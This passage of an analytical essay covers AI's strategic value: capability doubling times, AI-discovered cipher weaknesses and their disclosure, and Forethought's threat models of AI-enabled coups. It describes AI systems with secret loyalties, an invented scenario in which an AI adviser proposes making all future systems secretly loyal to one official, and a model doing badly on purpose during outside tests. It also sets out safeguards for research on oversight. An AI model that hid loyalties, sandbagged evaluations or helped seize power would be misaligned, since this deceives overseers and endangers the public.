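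METR, an organisation that measures what AI can do, gives a way to convert months into capability. It takes the longest task, mostly in software, that a model completes half the time, and measures the task by how long a skilled person would need for it. In November 2026 METR estimated that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. A lead of L months therefore multiplies it by

2^(L/3.6)

which is about 1.8 for three months, 3.2 for six months and 10 for a year. If the public's best model can do a task that takes a person eight hours, a holder six months ahead has one that can do about 25 hours of work.

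This ratio stays the same as long as the lead and the doubling time do. The holder would pull further ahead only if its AI sped up its own development more than rivals' AIs sped up theirs, as adherents of the dominance doctrine expect. How much power the holder gains from an AI that can do longer tasks also depends on the use. Being able to do 25 hours of programming instead of eight could help a great deal in breaking into a computer network, but hardly at all in persuading a parliament.

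A holder's lead over the public is also a poor measure of its lead over its nearest competitor, which may have an unreleased model of its own. Recent work on ciphers suggests that the lead over a competitor can be short.

### An attack on the ciphers of the future

Breaking ciphers is the use of AI most like the work of Bletchley Park. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that researchers using Mythos Preview had seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents, and improved an attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected any system in use. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that HAWK's developers, the government and some companies heard about the work before the public did.

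A more important result followed in November. Large quantum computers, if anyone builds them, could break much of the encryption that now protects the internet, so the US standards agency NIST has chosen replacements. Two of these, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on *lattices*, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. To break them, an attacker has to solve a problem such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position, which is extremely hard in so many dimensions. Both standards use lattices with a repeating algebraic pattern, which makes the computations faster but which an attacker may be able to exploit.

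Unreleased Claude models found a way for a quantum computer to do so. The number of steps in the attack grows much more slowly with the size of the pattern, n, than experts had believed possible. As a rough comparison, if an attack takes 2ⁿ steps, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the number of steps from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². If it takes n raised to the power log₂ n steps, the same change raises the number only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹.

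The number of operations in the real attack also depends on other, enormous factors, which protect the standards for now. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a review group of outside cryptographers, estimates that breaking even the smallest versions would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are still hopeless in practice. The new attack's advantage also comes from larger blocks, whereas stronger versions of the standards use more blocks of size 256.

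Even so, CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon. It recommends continuing the move to the new standards while preparing alternatives built on different mathematics. Anthropic's other findings strengthened the case for one alternative, lattices without the repeating pattern, which are slower.

*Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November and published the papers on 30 November. Publication ended the exclusivity, because anyone can now study the method and try to improve it. The attack cannot break a real cipher, so it reveals no messages. Keeping it secret would have gained Anthropic almost nothing and would have prevented outsiders from checking the work. The case therefore does not show what a company would do with a more valuable secret.

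### Weaknesses in ciphers now in use

Another set of discoveries comes closer to showing this. On 2 December three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption already in use. The agencies said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). But the National Security Agency called the discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption (The Korea Herald, *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'*, 2026). It urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to change their ciphers faster.

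Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. Both had been testing unreleased models. They told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to reveal and when. They are withholding the methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

The United States told Britain about a discovery through classified channels. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, would say only that it was new and valid and affected encryption algorithms in use. He expected it to remain "the domain of national security", beyond the reach of criminals (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not say whether the threat involved quantum computers, so outsiders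 cannot tell whether anyone could use it to read messages today.

Two companies and at least two governments thus share a secret about other people's ciphers, as Britain and the United States did with Ultra. Unlike Ultra's holders during the war, they warned everyone who might be affected. They had a good reason to, because governments, banks and AI companies in many countries now rely on the same few ciphers, and a holder who says nothing leaves its own side exposed to the next person who finds the flaw. Enigma's weakness exposed only Britain's enemies, because the British did not use it.

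That person may not be far behind, since two companies separately made discoveries of this kind within months of each other. In Axelrod's terms, persistence is low. The joint statement does not say whether the companies found the same weaknesses. Even if they did not, both were able to find weaknesses of this kind, and the statement notes that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research.

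The secret still has value despite the public warning. According to the NSA, adversaries are already storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. The United States could do the same to its adversaries, and changing ciphers in 2027 would not protect a message it recorded in 2020. Those who are slow to change ciphers will also stay exposed for years. American government agencies have until 2035 to finish the change, and some other countries will probably take longer.

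If the NSA can use the weaknesses to read foreign messages, Crypto AG is probably the best guide to what it would gain, which is an advantage in individual crises and perhaps in a small war. No such use is publicly known, so the visible effect so far is grade 0.

### What the developers have gained

The companies' clearest gain is influence over who learns what. They helped decide when the public would hear about the cipher weaknesses, and their findings led the NSA to issue new advice. They also decide which questions a model will answer. Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening their models' safeguards so that the models will not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used ciphers. These safeguards also apply to models used inside the companies, but the companies control the safeguards. A customer can have the same model as its developer and still be unable to get the most powerful answers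 from it.

This influence has limits. The companies can replace the ciphers on their own computers, and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended, but they can only advise everyone else. Britain has kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for its most important systems, and Whitehouse had to insist that such deadlines "aren't optional". He hopes the discovery will persuade organisations that doubted there would ever be a quantum computer able to break their encryption.

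The record is weaker evidence about a holder who wants to dominate others. Anthropic and OpenAI sell their services to the public and need customers to trust the internet, so they had commercial reasons to report what they found. A government seeking an advantage over its rivals might have said nothing. If it had used an AI in 2026 as quietly as the CIA used Crypto AG, it would probably have left as little trace.

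## What this means for scenarios in which a small group seizes power

The holder of an exclusive AI adviser could also use it against their own country. In Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a state. They think heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects are the most likely to try.

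The AI in these scenarios surpasses the best human experts at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. It also works, builds and fights, so most of the scenarios involve much more than advice.

### Three risk factors

Even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order. They could be replaced by AI systems that obey one leader, which Forethought calls *singular loyalty*. An AI could also have a *secret loyalty*, meaning that it would appear to serve an institution while working for someone else. If it helped to build later systems, it could make them secretly loyal too. The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to AI that can help with a coup, which could be dangerous even if no army or ministry had given AI any of its work.

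Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect fewer projects to have the strongest AI, and fewer people within each project to have access to it. The cost of developing the strongest models rises about 2.5-fold a year, which will exclude most organisations. The first project whose AI can do AI research may gain a large lead over the others. Governments may also merge projects for security, and a US congressional commission has called for an AI programme like the Manhattan Project. A project could restrict its best models to a few people for fear of misuse, while a chief executive or head of state demands full access. Many researchers need those models for their work today, but they could lose access once AI replaces them.

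There are also reasons to expect access to spread. The computing power needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold a year, so developers who are behind can catch up. Someone may also steal a leading model. By Forethought's count, only four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, but more than twenty have done so since. In 2026, leads over competitors have looked short, although developers kept the strongest models to themselves for months.

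### What the adviser contributes

In one invented scenario, the US government merges AI development into a single project in 2030 and puts Dr Nathan Reeves in charge. Reeves gradually replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons, and his private AI adviser suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. His AI workers build in this loyalty, nobody outside the project can detect it, and the armed forces buy the systems. When the president later tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

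The adviser gave Reeves an idea he might have had himself. Its prompting may have mattered more than the idea, because he was worried about misuse and had not set out to rule. The AI workers hid the loyalty, and the army's robots supplied the force. With the same adviser but human researchers and soldiers, Reeves would have had to persuade dozens of engineers to commit sabotage and then find troops willing to march on the White House.

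Forethought's other scenarios can be divided in the same way.

| Scenario | What advice could supply | What else the plotters need |
|---|---|---|
| A president hacks the army's robots and imposes martial law | The flaws to exploit | An army that already relies on robots |
| A chief executive secretly builds an army of tiny drones | Designs for the drones and factories | Robot workers, factories and trillions of dollars |
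| A head of state wins landslides, weakens the courts and dissolves the legislature | Campaign strategy, legal loopholes and timing | A party, and officials or AI workers to carry out the plan |
| Officers take over the AI adviser that the rest of the army uses | What to tell each officer | Access to that system, and soldiers to occupy key buildings |

Advice contributes most to a gradual takeover by the head of state, which is also the scenario with the most precedents. But it is uncertain how much better than people an AI would be at politics, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar concede in a footnote. An AI project could put millions of AI researchers to work on a new technology, and it is fairly clear why that would help, but much less clear what a million extra political strategists would add.

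### How the historical limits apply to plotters

A plotter would have less trouble acting on advice than a government does, because the person who asks the AI also makes the decision and nobody has to pass the advice on. But a plotter may believe good news too easily. People rarely get to attempt a second coup, so a plotter cannot learn from experience which of the AI's suggestions to ignore. A failed plotter can also lose much more than the Kenyan business owners who were already doing badly and lost money by following AI advice.

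A plot is easier to keep secret when it has fewer accomplices. If each accomplice has a 2% chance of giving the plot away, a group with 50 accomplices stays secret 36% of the time, and a group with ten does so 82% of the time. Many plots end before an attempt. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a global register at the University of Illinois, lists 281 conspiracies among its 1,161 coup events since 1945. An AI could reduce the number of accomplices needed by replacing the people who plan the operation, draft the decrees and write the speeches, but it could not replace the soldiers.

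The plotter also has little reason to use the AI sparingly. In Axelrod's model, holders save a source for rare events with very large stakes. A coup is such an event for the plotter, who will no longer need to hide how they did it if they succeed.

Victims who suspect nothing will not adapt, as the customers of Crypto AG showed for decades. A president who trusts the generals may be equally unprepared for a coup. But many states take routine precautions, such as dividing armed force among an army, a police force and a presidential guard. A gradual takeover by a president is hard to hide, because it proceeds through elections, court rulings and new laws. In Venezuela, opponents briefly detained the president, who returned to office and later won re-election. An AI would help such a president plan the next move, but the president would still face opponents who knew a struggle was under way.

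Even with superior advice, a small group trying to seize power still needs people to obey it. Portal could not make Harris bomb oil plants, even though he was Harris's lawful superior and both men wanted to win the war. A plotter asks for much more, often from people who have sworn to prevent a seizure of power.

### Coups as coordination games

A plotter may need very few people, though. Forethought mentions coups carried out by 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey and ten in Ghana. Gabon is a doubtful example, because French troops restored its president within days, and Powell and Thyne's coup dataset counts a coup as successful only if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Even without Gabon, the examples show that a coup can take far fewer soldiers than winning a war between states.

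In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh treats a coup as a *coordination game*, in which each player's best choice depends on what the others will do. Officers want to avoid fighting their own comrades and to end up on the winning side, so each tries to guess whom the rest will support. Tom Davidson summarises the book in an interview on the AXRP podcast, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*.

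Suppose, using invented numbers, that each commander gains 1 by ending up on the winning side, loses 1 by ending up on the losing side, and loses another 0.4 by joining the coup because he or she dislikes the plotters. If the coup has a probability p of succeeding, joining is worth p − (1 − p) − 0.4, and opposing it is worth (1 − p) − p. Joining is better once p exceeds 0.6. If every commander thinks the coup has a 20% chance, they all oppose it and it fails. If they all think it has a 70% chance, they all join and it succeeds, even though none of them wanted it to.

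This is why plotters seize radio stations and announce that they have already won. Sometimes they call the senior officers together, declare that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could win this way, even if most of the rest privately supported the old government. But under Lanchester's square law, a force outnumbered nine to one would have almost no chance of winning a battle.

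Advice is likely to matter more in a coup than in a war. An adviser who knows which general is wavering, which announcement will sound credible and when the president will be on an aeroplane could change the result without adding any soldiers. The plotters would still have to turn that advice into visible action, since officers believe a broadcast partly because they can see troops outside the station.

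An AI could have a larger effect by advising everyone else. If most officers consult the same system, whoever controls it can tell them all at the same moment that the army supports the coup. Double agents in Britain deceived Germany in a similar way before the Normandy landings, after spending years earning its trust. An AI that only answers questions could do this if the officers had no quick way to check with one another.

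Governments can use the same logic to defend themselves. During the attempted coup in Turkey in 2016, President Erdoğan appeared on television by video call and urged people to take to the streets, and the coup collapsed within a day. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) examines coups in about 130 countries between 1950 and 2021, a period in which their success rate stayed roughly stable. Communications changed from radio to smartphones in that time, so new ways of spreading a message seem to have helped both sides about equally. Exclusive access to a better adviser might be different, because the government would have no equivalent.

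### How much perfect planning could add

Past success rates limit how much better planning could help the average plotter. The standard dataset, from Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), has 457 attempts, about half of them successful. *coups and regimes* gives a later tally of the same data. If a share s of attempts succeed, perfect planning can multiply the number of successes by at most 1/s.

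| Count | Successes | Failures | Success rate | Largest possible multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne's data, later tally | 245 | 246 | 50% | 2.0 |
| Cline Center, attempts that took place | 472 | 408 | 54% | 1.9 |
| Cline Center, counting conspiracies as failures | 472 | 689 | 41% | 2.5 |
| *Empirical Global Games*, years with a coup attempt in each country | 376 | 463 | 45% | 2.2 |

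By all four counts, even perfect advice would only about double a coup attempt's chance of success. Real advice would help less, because some coups fail through accidents that nobody could foresee.

This ceiling applies only to the kind of people who have attempted coups, and they mostly tried because they thought they had a good chance. Suppose 100 groups would like to seize power. Ten have a 50% chance of success, and they try. The other 90 have a 5% chance, and they don't try. Five coups succeed. Perfect planning for the ten who try would raise that to ten. But if advice raised the other 90 groups' chances to 50% and they all tried, 45 more coups would succeed, even if the first ten groups did no better than before.

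The larger danger is therefore that more people try, or that someone tries in a country where coups have seemed hopeless. The later tally has 491 attempts in more than 12,000 country-years, an average of about 4% a year per country, but Bolivia alone had 23 and mature democracies had very few. If a president in a stable democracy has a 1% chance of seizing power by force, better advice could raise that chance by at most a hundredfold, rather than twofold. Nobody knows how far an AI could raise it. Soldiers who are loyal to a constitution, and who expect their comrades to be loyal too, would be hard to persuade whoever was advising the president.

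The advice could itself prompt the attempt, as it did with Reeves. Forethought suggests that a leader might consider a coup only after an AI had pointed out that a coup would best serve the leader's aims, and had produced a plan that would let the leader deny serious wrongdoing.

The ceiling also leaves out heads of state who expand their own power, because Powell and Thyne count an attempt as a coup only if it aims to unseat the sitting executive. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how AI could weaken civilian control, treats gradual consolidation by those in power as probably more plausible than a coup. No comparable success rate exists for gradual consolidation, because it is often unclear when an attempt has begun. Advice might help more here than in a military coup, since the leader already gives lawful orders and has years to use good answers. But the leader's opponents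 also have those years. Polish voters voted out their governing party in 2023, after eight years in which critics had accused it of undermining the courts.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

The conquistadors are evidence that a small group can win by cleverness. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) compares three campaigns from a period of less than thirty years.

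Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He took the emperor hostage in the Aztec capital, fled when the city rose against him, and returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized its emperor at a meeting and ruled through him. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque had captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, usually with about a thousand men, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did.

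Kokotajlo thinks better technology only partly explains how Cortés conquered Mexico. If Cortés had trained 500 local warriors to use his weapons and then left, they would probably not have conquered it. Kokotajlo suggests they would have lacked the skill in strategy and diplomacy that the invaders had gained from earlier conquests. He concludes that an AI with human allies to advise would not need godlike powers to take over.

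Matthew Barnett and others replied that the main cause was disease. They argued that an epidemic that kills most of an empire's people weakens it by more than the lost numbers, because its chain of command also collapses. Kokotajlo answered that Afonso had no help from disease. He added that the native empires would still have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards after losing 90% of their strength, and that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had captured the emperor and found allies. For a while he limited his claim to times of chaos and disruption, but he dropped that limit after reading three long histories.

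Disease does not seem to explain everything, then, but the campaigns are still weak evidence about advice. Kokotajlo's test gives the weapons to people without the cunning. The reverse test would give Cortés's cunning to his main allies, the rulers of Tlaxcala, who had no steel, horses or ships. They had fought the Aztecs for decades without defeating them, and a better strategist probably would not have won them an empire. Afonso captured ports rather than whole countries. These campaigns are also a biased sample because they succeeded. When asked about conquistadors who failed, Kokotajlo recalled perhaps a dozen expeditions that wandered around the Americas and starved.

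The conquistadors are a more useful precedent for coups. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Each victory brings new allies for the next fight. He estimates that Cortés's army was about 98% native. A commenter on the talk pointed out that the Spaniards worked through local rulers and kept the existing systems of tribute and forced labour, so in places they replaced one empire with another. That resembles Singh's account, in which a small group captures the top of a hierarchy and everyone else adjusts. But the Incas had never met Europeans, whereas modern generals know what a coup is, although none has faced a superhuman strategist.

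### Advice that leads to inventions

The history of intelligence is least useful as a guide if the AI can invent things. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total amount of thinking AI can do is growing more than 500 times faster. Once AI's research effort roughly equals that of humans, the combined total should rise very steeply. They expect the greatest gains in subjects such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller gains where research depends on slow or expensive experiments.

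A small lead could then become a large one. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a simple example, in which an economy has size e^(t²) at time t, so its growth keeps accelerating. A rival that is one unit of time ahead has an economy of size e^((t+1)²). The ratio between them is

e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1)

which is about 20 when t = 1 and about 150 when t = 2. With ordinary exponential growth, e^t, the ratio would stay at about 2.7 for ever. Accelerating growth is an assumption here, and shortages of energy, materials or computer chips could end it early.

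Someone with a weapon's design still has to build the weapon. Stolen plans saved the Soviet Union only a year or two on the atomic bomb, and a plotter would have the harder task of building weapons without the government noticing. Forethought thinks this would become feasible only once robots could do the manufacturing, since human workers might talk. Even then, its report considers this route less plausible than others, because a chief executive who openly set out to build a secret army would be taking a risk.

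Software is different, because the answer can be the finished product. If an AI writes a program for breaking into a network, the AI's owner needs only a computer to run it. Running the training code for a better AI takes a great many computers, but an AI company or a large government already has them. Limiting an AI to giving advice therefore offers little protection where software is concerned. Someone in Reeves's position could ask a question-answering AI for the code that makes the next model secretly loyal, and install it personally.

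Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI takes over AI research, software improvements alone would produce three years' worth of AI progress at recent rates. A rival four months behind would then be as far behind as GPT-2 was behind ChatGPT. This estimate is one researcher's judgement about something that has never happened. If it is roughly right, an adviser that can improve AI is far more useful to a plotter than one that can only forecast how the generals will react.

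### Ruling with fewer people

A group that has seized power still has to run the country. Davidson told AXRP about a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular throughout society that it handed power back. The government needed the cooperation of the people who opposed it, and sufficiently powerful AI might replace many of them.

Rulers also depend on other people for knowledge. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners could never run an economy well, because the relevant facts are scattered among millions of people and are often hard to put into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI weakens his case, because it can record knowledge that once existed only in people's heads and lets headquarters process far more information at once.

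Their model compares a headquarters that owns everything with one that leaves ownership to N local managers. Coordination from the centre multiplies the value of a manager's effort by λ, but the headquarters can handle only K local units. A manager working alone could still obtain a share α of that value. Central ownership is sure to produce more if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Suppose there are 100 local units and α is 0.2. If the headquarters can handle ten of them, coordination has to make local effort about 12 times as valuable before the formula guarantees that central ownership is better. If AI lets the headquarters handle all 100, an increase of just over 20% in the value of local effort is enough.

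Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of such a shift in American retailing. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. The four largest retailers' share of sales has grown from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. But this evidence mostly predates modern AI, and shops can merge for many other reasons. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect some decisions to stay local, such as those where conditions are unusual, speed is vital or the law requires a person to decide.

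The model describes firms whose members share the profits and never resist. Once headquarters knows everything a shop manager knows, the manager has less bargaining power but can still refuse to open the shop. The same is true of a governor or a police chief. An AI adviser could free a ruler from relying on officials' knowledge, but the ruler would still need officials to obey unless AI workers or robots could do their jobs.

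### Safeguards

Forethought recommends basing access to each AI ability on how dangerous it is. Companies should make AI that is good at strategy public where possible, or at least give it to legislators from every party, auditors and a large number of employees. Hacking ability should go first to the people who defend important systems. Weapons design should stay restricted, but several government bodies should oversee it.

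Sharing access to the AI is a sensible remedy for exclusive advice, as the treasure game from Mattsson and colleagues illustrates. It would let both sides reason equally well, but plotters would still have one advantage, because only they would know about the plot. If an opposition party asked the same AI how likely a coup was, the AI's answer could not take into account a general's private meeting.

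In April 2025, AI companies had no duty to tell the public what their internal models could do. Disclosure would help, because opponents have rarely managed to cut off a source of information they did not know about. The German navy, for example, kept using Enigma without knowing that the Allies were reading its messages. Even a short public description of a new model's abilities could therefore be valuable. It might understate those abilities, however, because a model with a secret loyalty could do badly on purpose when outsiders tested it.

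A computer can record every question and answer, which gives overseers of AI an advantage they never had with human advisers. A single question may reveal little, since a president can have good reasons to ask how emergency powers work or which judges are about to retire. The report therefore recommends that several people review patterns of use over many sessions, including use by the most senior staff. But according to *AI Integrity* (2026), senior leaders can often override the security controls that apply to everyone else.

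Several overseers are much better than one only if they are independent. If each of three independent reviewers has a 30% chance of noticing a plot, the chance that at least one notices is 66%. If all three owe their jobs to the plotter, or rely on the same compromised AI to read the records, the chance may be no better than 30%. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* similarly argues that dividing control over computer systems protects a government only if no single coalition can block every way of recovering. For the same reason, armed forces should not all take advice from one AI.

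Forethought admits that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards, but argues that most potential plotters are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. If so, discouraging attempts could matter more than defeating them, because perfect planning can only about double the success rate of people who would have tried anyway. One of the easiest safeguards is to train AI advisers to refuse to plan a coup, and to make sure that nobody, including the chief executive and the president, has a private version without that restriction.
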